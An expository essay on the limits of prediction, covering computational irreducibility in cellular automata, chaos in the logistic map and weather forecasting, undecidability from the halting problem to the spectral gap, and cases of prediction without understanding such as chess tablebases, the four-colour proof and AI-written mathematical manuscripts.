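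Israeli and Goldenfeld found other summaries of rule 110 that keep much more detail. With blocks of six cells, they could merge only two of the 64 patterns, and with blocks of twelve they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096. The distinctions they removed make no difference to the automaton's later behaviour, so these summaries remain as complex as the original and about as hard to predict. The other summaries they found for rule 110 were trivial. They did better with a universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, whose cells have 14 states. Blocks of two cells gave a summary with four values that never change, which tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. But this worked only because the design leaves part of the rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in so that cells keep their state.

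Rule 146 looks random and may be irreducible, though nobody has proved it. Its cells can be summarized in blocks of three, where a block counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1. The blocks then follow rule 128. This summary accurately describes how large regions of 1s shrink, but leaves out everything narrower than a block. If the starting row is random, only one block in eight counts as 1. The share falls to one in 512 after three steps of rule 146, and to about one in 33,000 after six. Soon almost every block is 0, while the cells inside the blocks can keep changing in complicated ways.

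A more useful case is rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic. Each 1 is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Counting the cars in each block of two cells gives a summary of 0s, 1s and 2s that shows where the road is empty, flowing or jammed. This may be all a traffic engineer needs, but a driver couldn't use it to find which cell in a half-full block is empty.

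Sornette draws a stronger conclusion from examples of this kind, that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. He considers Wolfram's message misleading because air molecules move chaotically but the gas still obeys a simple law. He is right that people can often predict a summary when they can't predict the details, but this helps only if the summary still answers their question. He offers rule 110 as an example of a supposedly irreducible system, but Israeli and Goldenfeld's search did not find variables that make its computations easy to predict. If such variables let us compute the exact outcome of every run very quickly in parallel, P would equal NC.

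### Does irreducibility guarantee emergence?

Philosophers call a property of a whole system emergent if it seems new and unexpected given what we know about the parts. Mark Bedau, Philippe Huneman and others have tried to explain this using irreducibility. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates their idea with a pendulum and a pinball machine. A formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, but to find out where the ball in a pinball machine will be, one has to play or simulate the game. Somebody might discover a formula for pinball one day, just as mathematicians eventually found one for the pendulum. On Bedau's account, irreducibility rules this out. The argument runs roughly as follows:

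1. The process that leads from the parts to the property is irreducible.
2. No observer can predict the outcome of an irreducible process except by simulating it.
3. A property that nobody can predict except by simulation is emergent.
4. The property is therefore emergent, and no scientific discovery will change that.

Tabatabaei Ghomi rejects the second premise. He argues that each of several precise meanings of irreducibility rules out prediction only if prediction must meet an unrealistic standard. Comparisons of how running times grow, such as Zwirn and Delahaye's, guarantee that one program is faster than another only as *n* goes to infinity. For example, if a program counts a colony of bacteria one at a time, its running time grows exponentially with the number of generations. A program that doubles the total each generation avoids this growth, but if it wastes a lot of time on each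 doubling, the first program can still be faster for about ten generations. Other meanings rule out only exact answers, or a single method that works in every case. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results show that an approximate description of an irreducible system may be reducible.

He then presents Bedau and Huneman with a dilemma. If emergence means that nobody can predict a system perfectly, all physical systems are emergent, because real measurements and forecasts always contain errors. If it means that nobody can predict a system well enough for ordinary scientific purposes, irreducibility doesn't guarantee emergence. Bedau has suggested that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda tried to measure it by the amount of simulation required, but Hovda acknowledged that this amount depends partly on the formal language used to describe the system.

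Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument succeeds against the second premise, but it shows only that irreducibility doesn't rule out good approximations. Someone still has to find them before irreducible systems can be predicted in practice. The argument is less persuasive for digital systems. Exact predictions of the weather may be too much to ask, but people routinely need the exact output of a computer program, and an approximate answer to a yes-or-no question may be useless.

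Zwirn and Delahaye make a similar argument about understanding. They suggest that consciousness might be impossible to understand if the process leading from neurons to consciousness is irreducible. Their argument depends on their view that understanding a phenomenon means being able to predict its final state from its initial conditions, or at least to anticipate it intuitively. On that view, nobody understands rule 30 if it is irreducible, although anyone can learn the whole rule in a minute and explain every cell in a given row. Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection also applies here, since someone who can't predict every detail can still anticipate the broad outcome.

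### Pockets of reducibility

In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that even irreducible systems are predictable in some respects, because each contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that take limited effort to work out. He thinks science has succeeded largely by concentrating on these pockets. Wolfram also distinguishes a system with a real shortcut from one that is only superficially reducible, meaning that its simulation can be made somewhat faster. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that he doesn't define the boundary between the two.

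Wolfram tested whether machine learning could find pockets of reducibility by training a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million runs of a cellular automaton. The network received the first half of each run and had to predict the rest. It predicted simple behaviour well but usually got the details of complicated behaviour wrong, and Wolfram notes that small errors made later predictions worse. The experiment is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, since a different network or more training might have found one. Wolfram acknowledges that the network sometimes improved suddenly during training and that he can't rule out further improvements.

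Even infinitely many pockets of reducibility may not let us predict what we want to know about a system. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that larger blocks keep adding new patterns that rule 110 can't produce after its first few steps. We can correctly predict that these patterns won't appear later, but many such predictions may still not tell us the result of the computation. Wolfram similarly points out that researchers can often choose questions that fall within a pocket, but they sometimes have to answer a question about nature that they didn't choose, and finding the answer may then take as much computation as the process itself.

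## Chaos and undecidability

An irreducible process is hard to predict even for someone who knows its rule and present state exactly, because the calculation takes so long. A chaotic system is hard to predict for a different reason. It is deterministic, but small errors in measuring its initial state grow exponentially, so a forecast soon becomes worthless. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer all of them correctly, even with exact data and unlimited time.

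### The logistic map

The logistic map takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 to

*x*′ = 4*x*(1 − *x*).

Starting from 0.3, the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) gives 0.84, then about 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. Biologists use the same equation, with other multipliers in place of 4, as a simple model of how an animal population changes from year to year.

Suppose someone measures the starting value with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. A single step can shrink a small error or multiply it by as much as four, but on average the error roughly doubles with each step. It reaches about 10⁻⁷ after 10 steps, 10⁻⁴ after 20 and 0.1 after 30. After 33 steps it is about as large as the whole range of *x*, and the forecast is no better than a guess.

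Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the general formula for this prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/*C*ε).

Here ε is the initial error, δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, and *C* is a constant that depends on the system. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which small errors grow. For the logistic map, λ is ln 2, and setting δ and *C* to 1 gives a horizon of 33.2 steps. Each extra decimal digit in the measurement divides ε by ten, which extends the horizon by only ln 10/ln 2 steps, or about 3.3. A forecast 1,000 steps ahead would need about 300 correct digits, far more than any instrument can provide.

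Yet the logistic map has an exact formula for step *n*. Write the starting value as *x*₀ = sin²θ. The next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step simply doubles the angle. After *n* steps,

*x*_*n* = sin²(2^*n* θ).

If the starting value is exactly 0.3, this formula can give *x*₁₀₀₀ to ten decimal places without calculating the 999 values in between. It requires θ to about 311 digits, but calculating every step would require similar precision at the start, as well as a thousand rounds of arithmetic. The map is therefore chaotic but not irreducible. The formula doesn't help a forecaster who has only measured the starting value, because the error in θ also doubles at every step.

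The map's long-run behaviour is predictable too, so someone who can't predict the value at step 50 can still give accurate odds for it. For almost every starting value, the share of steps on which *x* is below a number *a* approaches (2/π) arcsin √*a*. In the long run, *x* is below 0.1 on about 20% of steps, above 0.9 on another 20%, and between 0.4 and 0.6 on only 13%. The exceptions include a starting value of 0.75, which never changes.

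### How far ahead can people forecast the weather?

Weather forecasts also have a limited horizon, because forecasters measure the atmosphere imperfectly. They commonly judge a forecast by the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five and a half kilometres up. The forecast counts as skilful if its map of departures from the normal height has a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed map. By this measure, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the best model's horizon in 2019 at about 10 days, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier.

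They also estimated how much further ahead forecasts could reach with better measurements. They ran groups of ten forecasts from slightly different starting states, using the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In some groups the differences were as large as current measurement errors, and in others they were a tenth as large. The tenfold improvement extended the forecast horizon by up to five days. Even with the smaller differences, forecasts for 15 days ahead could disagree completely. One of them predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, when Europe had the cold spell and the United States had near-normal temperatures.

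Zhang and colleagues concluded that day-to-day weather outside the tropics probably has an intrinsic predictability limit of about two weeks. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned their method and experiments, according to *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Charney and others, whose early model of the atmosphere had errors that doubled every five days.

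The kind of chaos found in the logistic map is not enough to create an intrinsic limit on prediction, because each further digit of precision adds the same 3.3 steps to the forecast. In the atmosphere, errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to the larger scales. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less forecast time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days, for instance, and each further one added half as much as the last, even perfect measurements would add no more than ten days in total. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "butterfly effect" for this faster growth of smaller errors.

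### What machine learning has changed

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now match or beat the best physics-based models on many measures, using a small fraction of the computing power. They have reduced the computation needed for forecasting more than they have extended how far ahead forecasts reach. A network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained made skilful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, note that networks can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, and still depend on those models for training data and usually for their starting states. Forecasts of broad, slow patterns reach further ahead. A network called FuXi-S2S extended skilful forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a disturbance in tropical weather that lasts for weeks, from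 about 30 days to 36.

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit more directly. They took GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, and repeatedly adjusted its starting state to make the forecast match the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a subset of 61 that they optimised over 32 days, the forecasts stayed above the usual 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days. The method can't produce real forecasts because it needs the later weather as an input. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that some starting states produce forecasts that stay skilful this long, and they suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than meteorologists have assumed.

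But adjusting the starting state can also compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the improvement carried over, so the adjustments probably corrected some real measurement errors. But these results don't show that the atmosphere itself is predictable for a month.

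Neural weather models also lack the butterfly effect, which makes them doubtful evidence about its importance. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grew almost as they do in a physics-based model, and forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. But the one-hour version also runs 24 times for each day it forecasts and can add its own errors each time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

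Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a simpler and more convincing experiment on a standard toy model of the atmosphere, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them with about one-seventh the error of a network trained on every variable at every time step. They argue that the first network learned the average effect of the fast variables but avoided their rapid error growth. Discarding detail can therefore improve a forecast, even when the detail affects what happens next.

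Beucler and colleagues explain that climate projections estimate how the statistics of the weather will change under new conditions, such as higher levels of greenhouse gases, and don't try to predict the weather on a particular day decades ahead. Chaos doesn't rule this out, just as it doesn't rule out predicting the logistic map's long-run distribution. The difficulty is that the conditions are changing. If the multiplier in the logistic map falls from 4 to 3.83, the values settle into a cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. Someone could work this out from the equation, but not from a record of how often each value occurred under the old multiplier.

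AI climate models that learn from the historical record have a similar problem. In the first phase of AIMIP, a project that compares such models, several reproduced the main features of the atmosphere since 1979. But some of them underestimated the warming trend, and the models gave different results when researchers raised sea-surface temperatures uniformly.

### The halting problem

Running an irreducible process for a million steps reveals what it does at step one million. But running it longer doesn't always settle whether something will ever happen. A program that hasn't stopped after a million steps might stop at the next one or run forever.

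Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a program *H* takes any program *P* and any input *I*, and always answers correctly whether *P* stops on *I*.
2. Use *H* to build another program, *D*. Given the text of a program *P*, *D* uses *H* to find out whether *P* stops when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, *D* loops forever. If the answer is no, *D* stops.
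3. Now run *D* on its own text. If *H* answers that *D* stops, *D* loops forever. If *H* answers that *D* loops forever, *D* stops. *H* is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Proofs that other problems are undecidable usually start from the halting problem. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) describe the common strategy of encoding the halting problem in the new problem, so that a method for solving the new problem would also solve the halting problem.

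Turing's proof shows that every proposed method for deciding whether programs halt fails on some program, but a different method may handle that program easily. For any single program and input, one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right answer, though finding out which one can be hard.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in the early 1950s. His theorem covers properties that depend only on which inputs a program stops on and what it outputs for them. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it.

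To see why, suppose that a program that never stops on any input lacks the property, and that some program *Q* has it. To find out whether *P* stops on *I*, we can write a new program that first runs *P* on *I*, ignores the result, and then does whatever *Q* does. If *P* stops, the new program behaves exactly like *Q*, so it has the property. If *P* doesn't stop, the new program never stops on any input, so it lacks the property. A method for detecting the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If programs that never stop do have the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.

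The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program has the property, and it doesn't cover questions such as whether a program stops on a given input within 1,000 steps, which anyone can answer by running the program for that many steps.

It also doesn't automatically apply to a restricted class of programs. If a program has finitely many possible inputs and always stops within a known time, trying every input settles any question about its input-output behaviour, although this may take far too long in practice. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, whether a program ever outputs 0 can still be undecidable, even when every program in the class is guaranteed to stop.

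Programmers can also write a program together with a proof that it has the desired property, and a simple algorithm can check the proof. The checker will reject some good programs because nobody has supplied a proof, but it won't accept a bad one. Anyone who argues from Rice's theorem that AI is uncontrollable has to take this option into account.

Ganguly argues that no reasoning system can compute, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. He only sketches a proof, and even if it is right, it rules out only a method that works for all of them. The calculation is still possible for some chaotic systems, such as the logistic map, where it takes one line.

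### The fifth busy beaver value

Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver problem in 1962. It concerns Turing machines that use the symbols 0 and 1 and start with a tape of 0s. A machine with *n* states has 2*n* rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Some of these machines stop and others run forever. *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before stopping.

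An algorithm that computed *S*(*n*) for every *n* would solve the halting problem for these machines, because a machine still running after *S*(*n*) steps will never stop. No such algorithm exists, but each *S*(*n*) is a definite number that people may be able to find. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of *S*(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that this number was *S*(5).

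*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration of mostly non-academic contributors proved that value. There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables for five states. The proof reduces them to 181,385,789 machines by ignoring rules that a machine never reaches and treating tables that differ only in the names of their states as the same. It then applies a series of "deciders", algorithms that classify a machine as stopping, never stopping or unknown. No decider can work for every machine, so the contributors designed each one to handle a large family of machines.

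Almost all the deciders use a form of abstraction. They replace the exact configurations a machine passes through with a larger set that is easier to describe. The machine never stops if this set contains the starting configuration but no stopping configuration, and every step from a member leads to another member. Proving this doesn't require working out where the machine will be at any particular step.

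Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys completed the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

The sixth value is much harder. Blanchard and colleagues reported that about 1,214 six-state machines remained unsettled. One of these, called Antihydra, amounts to a problem in number theory. It involves a sequence that starts at 8, where each number n is followed by 3n/2 if n is even and (3n − 1)/2 if n is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

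If odd and even numbers occur about as randomly as heads and tails, the chance of this is less than one in 10^224,000,000. But the sequence isn't random, and mathematicians expect a proof to be very hard because the rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which is still unsolved. Running the machines won't settle the value either. One six-state machine is known to stop, but the number of steps it takes is larger than a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

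For large enough *n*, the value of *S*(*n*) can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and stops if it finds one. Proving the value of *S*(748) would establish whether this machine ever stops, and therefore whether ZF is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the proof would need stronger axioms. Undecidability doesn't rule out an answer in any particular case, but some cases can't be settled from a given set of axioms.

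### The spectral gap

Undecidability also occurs in physics. The spectral gap is the energy difference between a material's lowest-energy state and the next one up, and it determines much of how the material behaves at low temperatures. Physicists call a model of a material gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive amount as the model grows without limit, and gapless if the energies above the lowest one form a continuous range.

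*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no algorithm can determine whether every model is gapped or gapless. For each whole number *n*, the paper constructs a model in which particles on a square grid interact only with their neighbours. The model is gapped if a certain universal Turing machine stops on input *n*, and gapless if the machine runs forever. An algorithm for detecting the gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

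The model's lowest-energy state encodes the history of a computation. A non-repeating tiling pattern divides the grid into squares of many sizes, with a copy of the computation along one edge of each square. If the computation stops, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy, so the total grows with the grid. The model links this extra energy to the presence of a gap.

Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that particular cases may still be solvable, and they cite several models already proved gapped or gapless by others. They also show that, for any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind, there are particular models that the axioms can't prove gapped or gapless. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) gives a partial answer, a procedure whose upper bounds converge on the gap in the interior of a material. If the gap is smaller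 than 0.1, for example, the procedure will eventually prove it. No general algorithm can produce lower bounds that converge on the gap, or calculate how quickly the upper bounds do.

The result may also depend on unrealistically exact interactions. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia showed that, in a later version of the construction for a one-dimensional chain of particles, adding an arbitrarily small energy term makes the problem decidable. In the original design, dividing the chain into segments lowers the energy slightly, and this reduction shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. A small fixed energy penalty on each boundary outweighs the reduction unless the segments are short. A computer can then solve the problem by checking chains up to a certain length, which depends on the size of the penalty but not on the Turing machine's input. This proof covers one family of models and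 one kind of disturbance, so other undecidable models may be more robust.

### Four barriers compared

People often treat these barriers as one. In *Prediction*, for example, Sornette and Osorio (2010) write that most dynamical systems are provably irreducible, and explain this by saying that no rule shorter than a system's output can generate it. That defines incompressibility, which doesn't limit how quickly anyone can compute the output. They correctly argue that a coarse-grained description can restore prediction. Their first example is rule 110, which they describe as relatively simple and predictable once coarse-grained, but the simple summaries that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it reveal nothing about what it is computing. They then compare rule 110 with the air in a room, but the barrier there is chaos. The molecules' paths soon become unpredictable, although the air still obeys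 the gas law.

| Barrier | What it forbids | What it leaves possible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressibility | An exact description appreciably shorter than the object | A short lossy description that answers chosen questions | A record of a million coin tosses |
| Irreducibility | Computing later states substantially faster than by running the process | Running the process, and sometimes predicting a summary of it | Rule 30 (suspected, not proved) |
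| Chaos | Forecasting the exact state far ahead from an imperfect measurement | Short-range forecasts, and often long-run statistics | The logistic map |
| Undecidability | One algorithm that answers every question in a class correctly | Answers in particular cases, and methods for restricted classes | The halting problem |

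## Prediction without understanding

Incompressibility, irreducibility, chaos and undecidability all limit what people can describe or predict. But people can also predict a system very well without knowing why it behaves as it does. In the thirteenth century, a monk at St Albans recorded when high water reaches London Bridge on each day of the Moon's cycle. A boatman could plan a trip with this table, but he couldn't use it to work out what would happen to the tides without the Moon. Someone who knows Newton's 1687 explanation can work out that the tides would be much smaller but would not disappear, because the Sun's gravity also raises them.

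A person understands a system if they can say, without running it, what would happen if some part or condition changed, and why. To predict what the system will do, they only need to get the outcome right. This definition of understanding is close to the view of the philosopher James Woodward, who ties explanation to questions about how things would have gone if conditions had been different. Understanding comes in degrees, because a person may be able to answer these questions for some changes but not others.

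### Hempel and the flagpole

In a rival account published in 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the conditions at the time. Anyone who had made the same derivation before the event would have predicted it, so explanation and prediction differ only in timing. On this account, someone who could derive everything a system does would fully understand it.

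A standard objection to Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation uses a flagpole. When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground. Since light travels in straight lines, we can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the length. Both derivations give the right number, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres high. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its end does nothing to the pole. The account misses this difference, which we can see by asking what would happen if the pole or the shadow changed.

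### Donkey Kong and the 6502

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of brain research on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand. It has about 3,500 transistors and ran the Apple I and the Atari games console. They simulated every transistor, so they could record all of them at once and disable any of them. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, in place of an animal's behaviours.

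Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still started. A little under half of the transistors made no difference, and a similar number stopped all three games. The rest stopped only one or two. A researcher could mistake the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong for "Donkey Kong transistors", but they belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding numbers, which the games use at different times.

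The other analyses also produced results that would have looked respectable in a study of the brain.

| Method | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | Some transistors were most active at particular brightnesses | These transistors do not have the job of representing brightness |
| Average the activity over regions of the chip | Fluctuations resembling those in brain recordings | How the chip computes anything |
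| Reduce all the recordings to a few shared patterns | Signs of the clock and of the signal for reading and writing memory | How the chip carries out an instruction |

The design Jonas and Kording were looking for can be described in a few sentences. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves numbers between a few small stores and an arithmetic unit, and goes on to the next instruction. None of the analyses recovered this description. More data of the same kind could not have helped, since the recordings already included every transistor. Jonas and Kording were challenging a common belief among neuroscientists that the field's main problem is a shortage of data.

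The simulation also raises a difficulty for Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation. It contains the rules by which transistors switch and the exact starting state, so it can derive everything the chip does. But someone who had only the simulation would have to run it again to find out what removing a transistor does, and would still not know why the removal has that effect.

The study is less discouraging than its title suggests. In their summary, Jonas and Kording write that many of the methods fall short "when used naïvely". An experimenter who could run any program on the chip would learn more by giving it one instruction at a time than by watching it play *Pitfall*. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests describing the chip one module at a time, then using the wiring to work out how the modules fit together. People have already done something similar.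 Enthusiasts photographed a real 6502 and traced its circuits, which supplied the wiring for the simulation. Anyone who knows what a logic gate looks like can pick out the gates in such a tracing.

So the methods failed on a system that people can understand, mostly because they did not look for things like instructions and gates. Even a better search might not work on a brain. According to the Stanford article, nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's, and Thompson's evolved circuit shows that a working system may not be so neatly divided.

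### Chess endings that nobody can explain

An endgame tablebase gives the result of every chess position with a small number of pieces, assuming perfect play. A computer builds it backwards:

1. It lists every position with the chosen pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
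3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, or about 424 trillion positions. In some of them, the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. A grandmaster can play through such a win and confirm that every move is correct, but for hundreds of moves neither side appears to be making progress. Nobody has stated a principle that would let a player find these moves without the table.

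A chess tablebase perfectly predicts the result of every position it covers, but it contains no explanation of those results. Suppose the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win for the side giving it, instead of a draw. The old table would be unreliable, and a computer would have to build a new one. But a moderately good player could say immediately that many drawn endings with a king and pawn against a king would become wins, because the defender often draws them by reaching stalemate.

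A principle may exist even if no one has stated it. Chess books had long treated one defensive set-up with a knight against two bishops as a safe draw, until Ken Thompson's database showed in the 1980s that the bishops win, in up to 66 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn later studied such databases and drew practical advice from them in his books. This took a strong player a great deal of work even for endings with four or five pieces, and it may or may not be possible for the longest seven-piece wins.

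### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Programs that play whole games of chess can't use a table of every position, because there are far too many, so their moves are very good but not certain to be the best. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter observes that players trust these engines even when the moves make no sense to them. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers, but Carter thinks that a human partner had nothing left to add after 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess.

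In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues investigated whether people could at least learn from AlphaZero. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations. The researchers recorded its neural network's activity along the continuation it preferred and along a worse one. They then searched for patterns of activity that were consistently stronger in the preferred continuation, and treated each as a candidate concept.

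The researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each candidate concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new examples. To test whether a concept was new to people, they also required that it be easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations in further examples, and solved a new set of puzzles. All four scored higher on the second set, by between about 6 and 42 percentage points. Each set had only about a dozen puzzles, so the smallest gain was about one more correct answer.

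The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last set. AlphaZero also gave no reasons in words, so the players had to work out the idea from its moves, and a player can learn to choose such moves without being able to explain them. Schut and colleagues had discarded whatever a weaker network couldn't learn, so their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. But they are reasonable evidence that some of it can be taught, which Carter's picture of engines beyond the human frontier leaves out.

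### The four-colour proof

Mathematicians can similarly know that a theorem is true without knowing why. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using more than a thousand hours of computer time.

Their strategy is easy to follow. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one. For each arrangement, a computer then checked that any map containing it can be coloured with four colours if every smaller map can. The smallest map needing five colours therefore can't contain any of the arrangements, but it must contain one, so no such map exists.

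The simplest arrangement can be checked by hand. If a country has three neighbours and the rest of the map is already coloured with four colours, the neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for that country.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof, that is, read it through and check it, as mathematicians had always been able to do with proofs. He argued that accepting the theorem meant relying on a machine, much as people rely on the result of an experiment, and that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof.

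Paul Teller replied that being surveyable helps people recognise a proof but isn't part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long hand calculations also require trust in whoever did them. In 2005, Georges Gonthier greatly reduced the worry about errors by verifying the whole argument with the proof checker Coq. These are good answers to the claim that people don't know the theorem is true, but they don't address whether anyone understands why it is true.

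Mathematicians understand part of the reason four colours are enough for any flat map. Every flat map has a country with at most five neighbours, and the proof's list of arrangements depends on this fact. On the surface of a doughnut, seven countries can each border the other six, so some maps need seven colours. Someone who knows the proof's strategy can see why it fails there, but has no better reason why flat maps never need a fifth colour than that the computer found no exceptions among the cases.

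### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had written about 372 groups of mathematical problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete proof in Lean at 42%.

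Lean, like Coq, is a programming language for proofs. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) quotes David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A short program can check any such list, however long it is.

According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the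 results that have no Lean proof, which are the majority.

A correct Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so somebody has to check that it matches the statement mathematicians cared about. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the collection. They thought there was little room for a mismatch in the most celebrated result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

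The Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who studies the paper is learning an argument that Lean never checked.

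Opinions on readability are harsher than those on correctness. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. In a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru (2026), Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but that nearly two months after its release he did not know whether anyone understood it.

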